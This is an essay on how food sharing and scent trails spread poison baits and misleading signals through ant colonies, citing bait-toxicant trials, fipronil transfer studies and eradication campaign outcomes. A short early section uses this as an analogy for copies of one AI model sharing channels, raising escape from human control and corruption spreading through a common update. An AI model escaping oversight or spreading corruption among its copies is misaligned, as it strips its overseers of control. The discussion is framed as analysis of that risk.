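# Shared channels as colony-wide vulnerabilities: poison baits, trail manipulation and ant mills, and what they suggest about AI copies

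## How ant colonies share food and signals

A mature ant colony has a few dozen workers in the smallest species and as many as 22 million in some African driver ants. The colony gathers food, raises young and moves to new nests as a unit, though no ant directs it. Much of this depends on shared channels, which are routes by which members of a group routinely take in material or information from each other. Many ants pass liquid food from mouth to mouth, and many lay scent on the ground for nestmates to follow. Pest controllers use food sharing to get poison to queens. Scent trails can lead foragers to the wrong place, and among army ants they can keep a crowd of workers walking in a circle until the ants die.

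### Queens, workers and brood

AntWiki's *Life in an Ant Colony* describes a typical colony as an egg-laying queen, many adult workers and the brood (eggs, larvae and pupae). The workers, all female, build the nest, forage, defend the colony and tend the queen and brood. They generally lay no eggs. Males live in the nest only until they fly off to mate.

An ant queen does not rule her colony. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 3* (part of the online text of Hölldobler and Wilson's 1990 monograph) describes the usual life cycle, in which a young queen mates, digs a small chamber and raises her first workers on her own body reserves. Those workers then take over the foraging, digging and nursing, and the queen does little from then on except lay eggs. She depends on the workers for food, and they depend on her because only her eggs can replace workers that die.

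A colony with a single queen is therefore vulnerable, because if she dies it still has its whole workforce but can no longer renew it. Kronauer, Schöning and colleagues (2009), in *Colony fusion and worker reproduction after queen loss in army ants*, removed queens from colonies in the field. According to Harvard Gazette's *Orphan army ants join nearby colonies* (2009), seven of the ten colonies merged with a neighbouring colony, where the newcomers gradually lost their old colony odour and became full members within days. The team lost track of two others. The last stayed on its own and reared 31 winged males, against some 3,000 in an intact colony. A colony can thus cease to exist while its workers live on under another queen, as happened with the seven that merged.

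Those 31 males point to an exception to the rule that workers do not breed. Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs, so in some species a worker that has never mated can still produce sons. *Ant workers produce males in queenless parts of multi-nest colonies* describes this in *Temnothorax crassispinus*, a small ant whose colonies may occupy several nests at once. Producing sons gives workers in an orphaned colony a last chance to pass on some genes, but it does not save the colony, because males do no work.

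Other species keep many queens, and the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is the extreme case. Angulo, Guénard and colleagues report in *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile*, a literature review, that every year in late spring its workers kill up to 90 percent of the mature queens in their own colony. This does not harm the colony. Mature queens give off chemicals that lead workers to attack queen larvae, so killing them seems to let workers rear more new queens, though Angulo and colleagues think the causal link still needs proof. The young queens mate inside the nest within hours of emerging and lay eggs a few days later. Workers can also leave with one or more queens and start a new nest nearby, a process called budding. Anyone trying to destroy such a colony has to account for the queens that survive and how fast new ones can replace those that die.

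### The crop and the passing of food

Most ants in a colony never leave the nest to look for food. A small minority, the foragers, bring it in for everyone. They carry liquid food in the crop, a storage stomach ahead of the digestive one. A forager drinks until her crop is full or nearly so, walks home and brings up a droplet, which a nestmate drinks from her mouth. The liquid goes into the nestmate's own crop and mixes with whatever is already there. Passing liquid food this way is called trophallaxis.

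The second ant can keep the food or pass it on to a third, and so on. Food also reaches the larvae and the queen, who cannot get their own. Food in the crop is undigested and still available to others, so biologists also call the crop the "social stomach". An ant draws on it a little at a time for her own needs. In *Colony entropy*, Greenwald, Eckmann and Feinerman (2019) tracked sugar water through colonies of one carpenter ant species and found that the food each forager collected reached practically every member.

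The amount of food foragers bring in depends on demand inside the nest. Hungry ants beg for food, and *Feeding and Stocking Up*, a study of exchange patterns in ants, traces the demand mainly to the larvae and the queen. As more of the colony fills up, foragers find fewer ants to feed. *Ant trophallactic networks* describes how they then go back out with much of the load still in their crops and eventually stop going. A forager can therefore respond to demand based on how easily she unloads her food, without information about the colony's total stores.

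When ants share liquid food by trophallaxis, they also pass on whatever is dissolved in it. *A spatiotemporal analysis of the food dissemination process and the trophallactic network*, a study of the black garden ant, lists hormones, symbiotic microbes and information about nutritional needs among the things that trophallaxis spreads. The exchange also helps blend the colony's common odour, which ants use to tell nestmates from strangers.

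Meurville estimates in *The evolution of a social transfer and a socially transferred material* that about half of ant species practise trophallaxis. Claims that rely on food sharing therefore apply only to those species, and they apply better to liquids than to solids.

### Scent trails and recruitment

A pheromone is a chemical that one animal releases and another of its species responds to. A trail pheromone is one that ants lay on the ground to guide nestmates along the same path. In the simplest case, a forager finds food, feeds, and touches the tip of her abdomen to the ground at intervals on the way home. Nestmates that come across the scent follow it out toward the food. Biologists call it recruitment when returning foragers bring more ants to a place that most of them have never visited.

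If the recruits also find food, they lay scent on their way back. This strengthens the trail, so more ants follow it and strengthen it further. This is positive feedback, a process whose result strengthens its own cause. Suppose each returning ant recruits three others. The first forager brings three ants, those three bring nine, and the fourth round brings 81, none of which had discovered the food themselves. Real trails are less regular. Some ants lose the path, some lay no scent, and the strength of their response depends on the amount of scent, a relation researchers have described with equations.

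This kind of growth has limits. Trail scents evaporate, so a path fades when ants stop reinforcing it, and foragers returning from an exhausted source generally stop marking the way to it. Czaczkes, Grüter and Ratnieks (2015), in *Trail pheromones*, stress that negative feedback works alongside positive feedback to steer a colony among the food sources it has found. They also point out that the trail often complements what an ant already knows, particularly her memory of a route. An experienced forager may have both to guide her, whereas a new recruit has only the trail.

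*Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency through a computationally inexpensive forager movement rule* argues that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a communication system that requires less of each brain has an advantage. A trail does this by keeping the record on the ground. One ant changes the surroundings and the next responds to the change, a process called stigmergy. No ant has to remember how many others found food in a given direction, because the strength of the scent roughly indicates the number.

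A colony can therefore act sensibly without any ant knowing the whole situation. Thousands of workers can converge on a rich food source and desert a poor one, although none of them has compared the two. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 9* calls the colony a "dense heterarchy". It is dense because any ant is likely to communicate with any other, and a heterarchy because it has no chain of command. An attacker has no headquarters to capture, but could still target the contacts and trails that connect the ants.

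### The Argentine ant and the army ants

The Argentine ant is a small species native to the Paraná River basin in South America. Trade has carried it around the world, and Angulo and colleagues count outdoor populations in 40 countries outside its native range. It eats other insects and carrion, but it also drinks a lot of plant nectar and honeydew, the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. It quickly finds new food sources and recruits nestmates to them, and where conditions allow, its trails persist and its workers forage day and night. Because it shares the sugar it drinks, follows strong trails and lives well in the laboratory, it is well suited to research on both channels.

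The Argentine ant also forms supercolonies, which are populations of many connected nests and many queens whose workers mix without fighting. Ants of most species attack workers from other colonies, which they recognise by waxy compounds on their bodies. Argentine ants outside their native range descend from a few founders, so they vary little genetically and carry similar compounds, and workers from distant nests treat each other as nestmates. The main European supercolony runs for more than 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of Portugal, Spain and France, according to *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*. Supercolonies in the native range span six kilometres at most.

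The 6,000 kilometres are the distance over which one can carry an ant without starting a fight. Food travels much less far. In field studies, sugar has moved tens of metres between neighbouring nests. Where two supercolonies meet, their workers fight and friendly exchange stops.

Army ants hunt live prey in mass raids. *Colony expansions underlie the evolution of army ant mass raiding* (Chandra, Gal and Kronauer, 2021) describes many thousands of ants streaming out of the nest together. The best-studied species is *Eciton burchellii*, which lives in the forests of Central and South America. According to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16*, its colonies have 150,000 to 700,000 workers and one mother queen. The workers hook their legs together to form a mass up to a metre across, which holds the queen and brood and takes the place of a permanent nest.

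At dawn the mass loosens and a column moves out at up to 20 metres an hour. The workers are nearly blind and follow scent trails. Those at the front advance a few centimetres on to unmarked ground, lay a little trail, and turn back into the crowd while others take their place. A worker that meets prey lays an extra trail, which draws nestmates in that direction. The big pale soldiers along the flanks have little influence on the rest and serve mainly as a defence force, though the nineteenth-century naturalist Thomas Belt took them for officers directing the march.

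Army ants are unusually dependent on scent trails and on each other's company. Workers rarely leave the moving group. When the colony moves to a new site at night, the queen follows the same scent trail as the workers, and she can follow it even if observers remove the workers around her. Groups cut off from the rest sometimes form a loop, called an ant mill, and circle until they are exhausted.

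### From ants to AI copies

A shared channel is useful because members act on what arrives through it without checking each item. A worker that tested every droplet of food, or retraced every trail to its beginning before setting out, would lose most of the benefit of living in a colony. But acting without checking also lets harm spread. An intervention here means any deliberate or accidental act on a group from one point. How far can a single intervention spread through a shared channel to repair, mislead or disable the whole group, and what stops it when it fails?

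AI copies are running instances of the same trained AI model. They all have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a given input. An operator can start thousands of copies from one stored file and give each a different job. The copies then behave differently because they receive different instructions and documents, but they all process those inputs in the same way. Ants in a colony, even sisters, are less alike than these copies. Like ants, the copies may also share channels, if they read from a common message board, work on the same files or take software updates from one source.

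Some people who think about large populations of AI copies fear that copies working together could escape human control, and want to know whether one act could stop them all. Others worry about copies that do useful work, perhaps in many organisations at once, and ask whether one corrupted message or update could make the whole population harmful. Both groups are asking whether a single action can affect every copy, so a safeguard against corruption might also make it harder to stop copies that have escaped control.

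## How a slow poison spreads through food sharing

A poison bait has to affect a whole ant colony from a single point. It combines a food that ants like with a poison, and often a dry carrier that makes the bait easy to scatter. Sugar water works as the food for Argentine ants. Baits for the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, usually use soybean oil soaked into corn grits.

A forager that finds the bait shares it with nestmates as she would any other food, and every ant that digests some of it takes in poison. The poison reaches the queen only if a worker that has already swallowed it is still well enough to feed her.

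The bait therefore has to meet two conflicting demands. It must act slowly enough that the first ants go on feeding others. It must also be strong enough to kill or sterilise the ants at the far end of the chain, whose food has passed through several crops and may have mixed with clean food in each.

### The route through the nest

In 1970, G. P. Markin published results from feeding radioactive sugar to laboratory colonies of Argentine ants. *Delayed toxicity as a critical factor in the efficacy of aqueous baits*, a 2004 study of sugar-water baits by Rust, Reierson and Klotz, summarises his work. Within four hours, 53 percent of the workers carried the radioactive label. One worker fed between 4 and 12 others, and food from a single worker reached up to 156 ants in 48 hours.

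Hunger affects how much food each ant receives more than how many ants are fed. According to *A spatiotemporal analysis of the food dissemination process and the trophallactic network*, Markin found that a donor in a starved colony gave nearly all the food in her crop to about 100 workers. A donor in a well-fed colony fed about as many ants but gave away less than a third of her crop, so a bait placed near such a colony could reach about as many workers but give each of them too little poison.

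Tracers of this kind show which ants end up with the food, but little about the path it took. *Ant trophallactic networks* describes a way to follow that path. The researchers glued a barcode about a millimetre wide to each ant's abdomen and put a fluorescent dye in the sugar water. A camera above the nest read the barcodes while a second camera, looking up through a transparent floor, measured the glow from each crop. They recorded 1,007 exchanges in one carpenter ant colony of a queen and 50 workers.

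A forager typically made about 14 trips between the food and the nest, and early in the experiment she unloaded about half of her crop on each visit. Some ants that never left the nest also distributed a lot of food. One of them gave away most of what she held in a burst of exchanges and later filled up again. Most exchanges were small, and together these moved twice as much food as the largest tenth. If a forager brought back poison, a nestmate would therefore usually take it in through several small meals from different donors.

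Greenwald and colleagues used the same method on three colonies and measured how much food passes in a single exchange. The most that can pass is the amount the donor holds or the free space in the recipient's crop, whichever is smaller. On average, the donor passed on only about 26 percent of that maximum, regardless of how full the two ants were. *Ant trophallactic networks* had described foragers receiving considerable amounts of food from nestmates, but in these later experiments they received negligible amounts.

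The small portions explain why food spreads to nearly everyone without mixing evenly. Greenwald and colleagues treated each forager's load as a separate kind of food and calculated how well the kinds had blended in each crop. Blending levelled off at about 80 percent of the maximum. For two equally common foods, that corresponds to crops that hold three parts of one to one part of the other. If half the foragers had drunk from a bait and half from clean sugar water, an ant with three parts of poisoned food would carry three times the concentration of an ant with one part. Computer simulations based on the recorded meetings suggested that the contacts alone would have allowed nearly complete mixing, and that the small portions prevented it.

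*A spatiotemporal analysis of the food dissemination process and the trophallactic network* followed five groups of about 53 black garden ants each for an hour after food arrived. About 20 percent of the ants took part in more than 60 percent of the exchanges, but the choice of partners looked random. An attacker would not need to find a particular well-connected ant, since the active ants exchange food with many different nestmates. But about nine ants in each group took part in no recorded exchange. The researchers recorded exchanges only once a minute and may have missed some short ones, but a few ants could plausibly have avoided a poison for at least that first hour.

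The black garden ants had gone hungry for four days beforehand, and the carpenter ants for weeks. All of them lived in single-chamber nests, and the black garden ant groups had no queen or larvae. Sugar spread through the carpenter ant colonies in less than an hour, but it may not spread as fast in a field colony with tens of thousands of workers and many chambers.

### What a bait toxicant has to do

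A poison with delayed toxicity leaves the eater alive and active long enough to share it. Stringer, Lofgren and Bartlett made this a formal requirement in 1964, while testing toxicants against fire ants at the US Department of Agriculture. In *Fipronil*, Collins and Callcott restate the 1964 requirements. A toxicant must kill with a delay over at least a tenfold range of doses, and preferably a hundredfold range. It must also pass quickly from ant to ant by trophallaxis and kill the recipient, without repelling foragers.

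The poison must also be slow but lethal over a range of doses, because ants don't all get the same amount. One forager drinks her fill at the bait, while another gets a droplet third-hand. Almost any poison is slow at some low dose, but if it acts fast at twice that dose, it will kill the first forager before she can spread it. If it has no effect at half that dose, many of the ants she feeds will survive.

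*The Development of Toxic Baits*, Williams's 1983 account of the same programme, gives a partly different version of the 1964 list. It includes the delay and the tenfold range, but its other requirements are that the toxicant mixes easily with carriers and is acceptable in the environment. Williams defines the delay as fewer than 15 percent of the workers dead after one day and more than 85 percent after 14 days. Elsewhere in the paper the second figure is 89 percent, which later researchers have also used. The difference hardly matters in practice, because both versions describe a poison that kills few workers on the first day and most of them within two weeks.

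To test a candidate chemical, researchers first placed 20 workers in a plastic cup after 14 days without food, let them feed for 24 hours on soybean oil containing the chemical, and counted the dead at intervals over two weeks. If a chemical passed at a concentration of 1 percent, they tested it again at 0.1 and 0.01 percent. They then tried the chemicals that passed this stage on whole laboratory colonies, each with a queen, brood and more than 40,000 workers, and finally on small field plots.

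Between 1958 and 1981 the programme tested 5,730 chemicals, 733 plant extracts and 647 special formulations. Of the chemicals, 86 percent killed too few ants and 8 percent killed too fast. Another 5 percent acted with a delay, but over less than a tenfold range. Only 30 chemicals reached the tenfold range, and only one, mirex, reached the hundredfold range. Fifty compounds were field-tested, and two reached the market. By contrast, the researchers tested only 150 chemicals for drenching individual mounds, where the ants don't have to spread the poison, and more than 50 of those became available to the public.

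According to Collins and Callcott, the number of commercial successes had risen to six by 1998, but two were already off the market. One of these was mirex, the best toxicant by the standard of delayed action. American regulators cancelled its registration in 1978 after evidence that it persisted in the environment, harmed some estuarine animals and might cause cancer.

Hydramethylnon, which replaced mirex and went on sale as Amdro, passed this test narrowly. In Williams's figures, a 1 percent solution killed 7 percent of the workers within a day and all of them by day six. A 0.1 percent solution killed 2 percent on the first day and all of them by day 14. A 0.01 percent solution killed only 20 percent in two weeks, so the usable range in this test was about tenfold.

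The cup test counts dead workers, so it can miss harm to the queen, on whom the colony depends. Avermectin, which a soil microbe produces, did badly in the test. At high strength it killed too quickly, with 65 percent of the workers dead on the first day, and at low strength it killed too few. The programme kept testing it partly because of its natural origin. In colonies of 45,000 to 120,000 workers, oil containing 0.0025 percent avermectin had killed only 30 percent of the workers after 16 weeks, but it had made the queens permanently sterile.

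Each colony received five grams of bait, which was 30 percent oil and contained 37.5 micrograms of avermectin in total. Destroying a colony with mirex took about 250 to 500 micrograms. The result is good evidence that poison taken up by foragers can reach the queen even in a very large colony. It also shows that a poison can end a colony without killing the workers. In a field test near Valdosta, Georgia, avermectin reduced an index of fire ant numbers by 81 to 87 percent, and at least 96 percent of the surviving colonies had no worker brood to replace lost workers.

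Collins and Callcott put fipronil, a newer insecticide, through similar tests. They judged its action suitably delayed at concentrations from 5 to 200 micrograms per millilitre of oil, a fortyfold range. At the lowest concentration, it had killed fewer than 25 percent of the workers after three days and 97.5 percent after 14. In tests on whole colonies, workers stopped repairing the nest and left open the small craters that water made in its surface, which healthy colonies closed within an hour or two. All the treated colonies died within 8 to 11 weeks, although foragers left some of the bait untouched at the highest concentration.

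Collins and Callcott conclude that fipronil spread through the colonies by trophallaxis, but they did not trace it from ant to ant, so the colony deaths are indirect evidence. In their field trial, most treated plots had lost more than 80 percent of their colonies after 6 and 12 weeks, but the untreated plots had also lost between 36 and 48 percent, so some of the decline evidently had other causes.

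### How far dilution lets a poison travel

Rust, Reierson and Klotz applied the idea of a usable range to the Argentine ant and defined it by the LT50, the time a given dose takes to kill half of the animals tested. They looked for the concentrations of boric acid, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam in sugar water that gave an LT50 between one and four days, long enough for the ants to share the food but short enough for the colony to collapse. The highest usable concentration was about 7 times the lowest for boric acid, about 13 for imidacloprid and about 15 for thiamethoxam.

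A simple hypothetical calculation shows what such ranges might mean inside a nest. Suppose that every ant that receives poisoned food already holds an equal amount of clean food, so each transfer halves the concentration. After *n* transfers, the food has 1/2ⁿ of its original strength. If the bait starts at the highest usable concentration, and that is *R* times the lowest, the food stays usable as long as 2ⁿ is no larger than *R*. With a tenfold range, it stays usable for three transfers, which dilute it 8-fold, but not for a fourth, which would make the dilution 16-fold. With a hundredfold range, it stays usable for six transfers, a 64-fold dilution.

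| Toxicant or standard | Usable range | Transfers survived if each halves the concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid, Argentine ants | about 7-fold | 2 |
| Imidacloprid, Argentine ants | about 13-fold | 3 |
| Thiamethoxam, Argentine ants | about 15-fold | 3 |
| Fipronil, fire ants | 40-fold | 5 |
| Stringer's minimum | 10-fold | 3 |
| Stringer's preferred standard | 100-fold | 6 |

Multiplying the range by ten adds only about three transfers, so even a large chemical improvement extends the reach modestly. A cautious manufacturer might also mix the bait well below the upper limit to avoid killing the foragers too early. With a tenfold range, bait mixed at a third of the maximum strength would stay effective through one transfer instead of three. A wide range is valuable partly because it gives the manufacturer this safety margin and still leaves room for dilution.

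Real colonies depart from this arithmetic in both directions. Most importantly, a starved ant has an empty crop, so the poisoned food she takes from a forager isn't diluted and she can pass it on at full strength. Laboratory tests on hungry ants may therefore make a bait seem more effective than it would be in a colony with plenty of other food.

In a fed colony, a single exchange can dilute the poison by much more than half. If a full donor feeds a recipient of the same size whose crop is half full of clean food, the recipient has room for half a cropful. Greenwald and colleagues found that recipients take, on average, about 26 percent of the room they have, which here is 13 percent of a cropful. The recipient's food then has only about a fifth of the donor's concentration. At that rate, a poison that works over a tenfold range of concentrations would remain effective through only one transfer.

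The halving rule underestimates the poison's concentration when ants feed more than once. Foragers return to the bait repeatedly and bring back more poison at full strength, so the concentration in the nest can rise again after the first dilution. The crop also empties slowly. *Ant trophallactic networks* found that in isolated workers that had drunk dyed sugar water, the dye's glow faded by only 10 percent in 15 hours.

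The harm to an ant depends on how much toxicant she absorbs, which is determined by how much she eats, how often she eats and how quickly her body clears the poison. Several weak meals may do as much damage as one strong one. The poison spreads for only a limited time, because sick foragers bring home less and colonies sometimes abandon a bait. The table is best used to compare toxicants under the same conditions, and it cannot predict how many ants a bait will kill.

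### A faster poison with late symptoms

If slowness itself made a bait effective, a toxicant that killed most workers within a day or two would work poorly. Oi and Oi (2006), in *Speed of Efficacy and Delayed Toxicity Characteristics of Fast-Acting Fire Ant Baits*, tested this with three commercial fire ant baits. One contained hydramethylnon, the slow standard. Of the other two, which their makers advertised as fast, one contained indoxacarb and the other spinosad.

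The old rule allowed a poison to kill at most 15 percent of workers in the first 24 hours, but indoxacarb killed 57 percent in that time and all of them within 48 hours. It still destroyed colonies better than hydramethylnon, the standard poison. More than 85 percent of the laboratory colonies given indoxacarb were dead within three days and all of them within six, whereas hydramethylnon had killed 60 percent after nine days. In the field, half of the areas treated with indoxacarb had no active nests within three days, while hydramethylnon took 11 days to reach that level.

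Spinosad, also a fast poison, killed 96 percent of the workers within a day but did not kill any of the laboratory colonies. In the field it never cleared more than 17 percent of the treated areas.

The likely explanation is that workers that had eaten indoxacarb showed few visible symptoms for at least eight hours, which gave them time to unload their crops and perhaps make several more trips. Many then died in quick succession. It took nine hours for 15 percent of them to die, compared with 16 hours for hydramethylnon and three for spinosad. The delay before the ants fall ill seems to be what matters, and the 24-hour limit is only a rough proxy for it.

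Three products are too few to prove this or to establish the minimum delay. They also differ in the strength of the toxicant and possibly in how much of the bait the ants will eat. But the comparison is evidence against treating the 15 percent limit as a strict rule. The old cup test would have classed indoxacarb as killing too fast, and some of the 466 chemicals that the programme rejected for that reason may have had a similar symptom-free period. Because the ants look healthy for most of a day, an observer also gets little warning of what is about to happen to the colony.

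### Poison by touch and from corpses

Some toxicants can spread without passing through an ant's crop. Ants groom each other, brush against each other in narrow tunnels and carry their dead to a refuse pile, and fipronil can spread through all of these shared channels. It works on contact as well as by mouth and does not repel ants, and billionths of a gram are enough to kill an ant.

Soeprono and Rust reported in 2004 that grooming, food sharing and carrying corpses all helped to move insecticides through Argentine ant colonies. In 2008, Choe and Rust compared eight ant insecticides. According to *Trap–treat–release* (Buczkowski, 2019), they found that only fipronil passed from ant to ant and caused substantial deaths among nestmates that had never touched the original deposit. Contact with poisoned corpses appeared to be the main route. Whether an insecticide spreads by touch therefore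 depends on the chemical.

In *Controlling invasive Argentine ants, Linepithema humile, in conservation areas*, Buczkowski and Wossler (2019) measured how many nestmates a single contaminated ant could kill. They sprayed workers with fipronil at the strength recommended on the label and put one in each group of 100, 250 or 500 untreated workers. All the ants in the groups of 100 died within 24 hours, and all the ants in the groups of 250 died within 72 hours. In the groups of 500, deaths levelled off at 61 percent after four days, with each sprayed ant killing about 307 nestmates on average.

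Chemical analysis showed that a sprayed ant carried about 78 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of fipronil. Divided among 307 victims, that comes to about a quarter of a nanogram each, if nearly all of it reached them. Unlike a forager at a bait, a sprayed ant cannot go back for more poison, so however freely the ants mingle, the number of deaths cannot exceed the amount she carries divided by the smallest lethal dose.

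The sprayed ants died within two hours, far too soon by the standards for baits. Most of the nestmates they poisoned died much later, with deaths rising steeply between 16 and 24 hours. The difference in dose probably explains the delay. A sprayed ant carried hundreds of times the amount that eventually killed a nestmate, while ants that picked up a trace from her could keep walking, grooming and touching others for most of a day. Her early death may not have ended the spread, because nestmates still had to handle her body.

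Buczkowski tested whether corpses spread poison among black carpenter ants. A single sprayed worker killed all 50 ants in her group within three or four days. He then placed 20 of the dead, none of which had been near the spray, with 50 fresh workers, and 90 percent of the fresh workers died within four days. When he instead used 20 ants he had killed by freezing, only about 5 percent died, so the bodies alone did no harm. The poison had passed from the first ant to a second set, and from their corpses to a third. Buczkowski knew of no earlier demonstration of this in ants.

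He also tried the method outdoors, on carpenter ants that nested in trees on a university campus. For each colony, he caught three times as many foragers as he had counted on the tree, sprayed them and released them at its base within an hour. He released an average of 182 ants per colony. After two weeks, he saw no ants on any of the eight trees that housed a whole colony, while counts on untreated trees had risen. When a colony occupied two trees, he released the sprayed ants only at the main nest. Activity on the second tree fell by about 90 percent within four weeks, and in five of the eight pairs it stopped on both trees.

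Buczkowski cautions that a count of zero does not prove that every ant in the colony is dead. Some of the early fall in numbers must also have come from the deaths of the sprayed foragers, which he had taken from the trees where he was counting ants. The continued absence of ants over 28 days is stronger evidence, since a healthy colony would have sent out new foragers. A later conference paper, Buczkowski (2025), in *Precision Targeting*, presents the same trials, so it adds no independent confirmation.

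The Argentine ant trial avoided the problem with the counts, because Buczkowski and Wossler collected the ants to be sprayed from outside their test plots. They released 10,000 sprayed workers in each of six plots, ten metres square, in a South African nature reserve. One day later the number of ants at food cards had fallen by 91 percent, and it stayed below the level in the untreated plots for the three weeks of the trial. If each sprayed ant killed 307 others, more than three million would die in each plot, but Buczkowski and Wossler expect transfer to be less efficient outdoors. Ants could also walk in and out of the plots, and nobody could count those in the nests.

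The trial didn't measure queens directly because the food cards attract foragers, and the laboratory groups contained only workers. Fipronil could well reach an Argentine ant queen by touch, but these experiments do not establish how often it does, and a colony has many queens. Buczkowski and Wossler suggest spraying brood instead of workers in future trials. Ants quickly carry exposed larvae and pupae back to the nest, which would put the poison underground and close to the queens.

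## How colonies resist poison baits and why campaigns fail

Laboratory colonies often have little to eat except the bait. Outdoors, a bait has to compete with other food and reach nests that nobody has found, and the ants can stop visiting it. Some field campaigns have removed nearly every colony from large areas, but most lasting successes have been in small areas.

### Results in the field

One of the clearest successes came from mirex, the only toxicant in the American fire ant programme that acted slowly over a hundredfold range of doses. *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies* (Banks, Lofgren and colleagues, 1964) describes dropping mirex bait from the air over 960 acres (about 390 hectares) of varied land. The 33 observation plots held 750 colonies before treatment, or about 23 per plot, and only one colony eight months later. That drop is much too large to explain as a decline that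 would have happened without treatment, although fire ant numbers can also fall that way, as they did in Collins and Callcott's trial.

The ants usually came back, though. Land treated in the first half of a year had fire ants again by the next autumn, while land treated in the second half stayed clear until the autumn of the following year. Banks and colleagues linked the timing to the mating flights of May and June, after which young queens start new colonies.

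According to the US National Toxicology Program, mirex treatment covered 132 million acres in nine states between 1962 and 1976, mostly from the air. The fire ant survived. In 1974 testimony reported by the Texas Observer (1976), William Hollaway, the US Environmental Protection Agency's fire ant expert, described a laboratory test in which three colonies had only mirex bait to eat for two days. Two died, but the third was completely normal ten months later. Hollaway also cited a study in which well-fed colonies did not distribute the bait throughout the nest. Three colonies are too few to give a failure rate, but the feeding study fits Markin's observation that well-fed ants share much less of what they carry.

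Mirex went off the market partly because it harmed other animals. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists delayed deaths and birth defects among its effects on wildlife and notes that it became more concentrated as it moved up food chains. The Environmental Protection Agency cancelled Mirex's registered uses in December 1977 but let people use some existing stocks until June 1978.

The best overall count of ant eradication campaigns comes from Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues (2016), who collected records of 316 campaigns against 11 species in *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*. They called a campaign successful if two years of monitoring found no ants. By that test, 144 campaigns succeeded and 74 failed. The other 98 had no known outcome, nearly all because they were still in progress. The success rate was 66 percent among campaigns with a known outcome, or 46 percent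 of all campaigns. Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2024), in *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, cite this review for the claim that around two thirds of eradication attempts have failed, but that reverses the review's result.

| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Unknown | Success rate where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow crazy ant | 28 | 46 | 41 | 38% |
| Little fire ant | 24 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
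| Bigheaded ant | 49 | 7 | 7 | 88% |
| All 11 species | 144 | 74 | 98 | 66% |

The overall rate is weak evidence about large infestations. Of the 137 successes with a recorded area, 122 covered less than 10 hectares. In total, the successes cleared about 9,500 hectares, and one campaign cleared 8,300 of those. Hoffmann and colleagues also left out the older campaigns that relied on organochlorine sprays, which regulators have since largely banned. Some of those campaigns covered tens of thousands of hectares and failed to eradicate the ants.

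The success rate could be too high or too low. More than half of the campaigns were unpublished, and Hoffmann (2011) had already complained in *Invasive ant eradication* that teams rarely publish their successes and failures. If teams are more likely to report successes than failures, the true rate is lower. On the other hand, when a team made several attempts on one population, the review counted every attempt before the last as a failure, which lowers the reported rate.

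Differences between species are also hard to interpret, because teams used different poisons and methods on each. About 85 percent of the yellow crazy ant failures came from one large Australian programme, many of them before the programme improved its methods. Across all species, campaigns that treated the land more often were more likely to succeed.

Campaigns against the Argentine ant had one of the highest failure rates. Summarising earlier field studies, Zanola and colleagues write that baits often control it for no more than 60 days, after which numbers recover or ants arrive from untreated land nearby. Part of the difficulty is that ants often prefer good natural food to the bait, according to *Palatability of insecticides and protein in sugar solutions to Argentine ants*. Some campaigns have succeeded, including one that eradicated the ant from 364 hectares of Santa Cruz Island in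 the United States.

Australia's fire ant programme has had one major success and one long struggle, both around Brisbane. Fire ants turned up near the city's port in 2001, in two genetically distinct populations about 20 kilometres apart. The programme eradicated the population at the port, which is the 8,300-hectare success in the review, using several toxicants, bait spread from the air and by hand, and liquid poison poured into nests.

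The other population, to the southwest, was nearly eradicated by 2004, according to an earlier modelling result cited in *Delimiting a species' geographic range using posterior sampling and computational geometry*. But the teams had concentrated on known infestations and the land near them. In June 2007 they discovered colonies at Amberley, outside the area they were managing, where fire ants had been spreading unnoticed for a long time. According to The Conversation, the programme had spent over A$275 million in more than 12 years, and the known infested area had doubled since 2004.

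After 25 years, the programme is still running and has not eradicated fire ants from Australia. The National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2024) reported treating 186,649 hectares under its current plan by the end of October 2024. In 2026, the Queensland Government said the ants had spread across more than 800,000 hectares, blamed its predecessors for the spread, and gave 2032 as the target for eradicating them from the country. *Red Imported Fire Ants and Australian households* (Watson and Campbell, June 2026) estimates that fire ants would cost households A$1.08 billion a year if they spread nationwide. *Australia is finally beating fire ants*, an opinion piece published by The Point in August 2026, argues that the programme has reached a major milestone and that this would be the worst time to stop.

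### How ants abandon a poisoned food source

While controlling ants in hospitals and research buildings, a member of Zanola's team noticed that liquid bait drew huge numbers of ants, but hardly any remained nearby a few hours later, even though the same baits act slowly in the laboratory. On the other side of the wall, the trails looked the same as before. *Ants Evade Harmful Foods Through Active Abandonment* recounts that the ants seemed to disappear even after tiny amounts of bait were used, which made it unlikely that they had all died.

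The team investigated this on Argentine ant trails at the University of Buenos Aires. They first checked whether the ants would drink the poison, which was 3 percent boric acid in sugar water. Of the ants that touched a drop, 97.8 percent drank from it, almost the same as the 98.4 percent for plain sugar water. Only 15.7 percent accepted sugar water containing quinine, which is bitter, so the ants could evidently reject a drop they disliked, and the boric acid did not put them off.

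The researchers then set up two small wooden bridges at least seven metres apart on the same busy trail, each leading to a platform with sugar water. Once ants were using both bridges, the researchers switched one platform to the poisoned sugar water and counted every hour how many ants were walking toward each platform.

Traffic did not change significantly for the first two hours. By the third hour, traffic on the poisoned bridge had fallen by 43 percent, and by the sixth, by 79 percent. It stayed about 80 percent down until the counts ended at eight hours. Traffic on the sugar bridge remained high throughout and tended to rise, so the ants were neither full nor generally unwilling to forage. These figures are averages from six trails.

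Few of the missing ants could have been dead. In the laboratory, the team let 120 ants drink the same poisoned sugar water, and 113 were still alive six hours later. Those ants had no nestmates to share with, so each kept her full dose, while foragers in a colony would have given some of it away.

In a second experiment, the team followed ants on five trails for four days. By the next morning, traffic on the poisoned bridge was 75.5 percent below its starting level, and it stayed low. After about a day, traffic also began to fall on the main trail beside the poisoned bridge. By the end, this decline reached four metres in each direction, but it never exceeded 43 percent. The main trail stayed as busy as before at the sugar bridge, seven metres away. In several trials, the ants had made a detour that left the trail before the poisoned bridge and rejoined it a couple of metres beyond.

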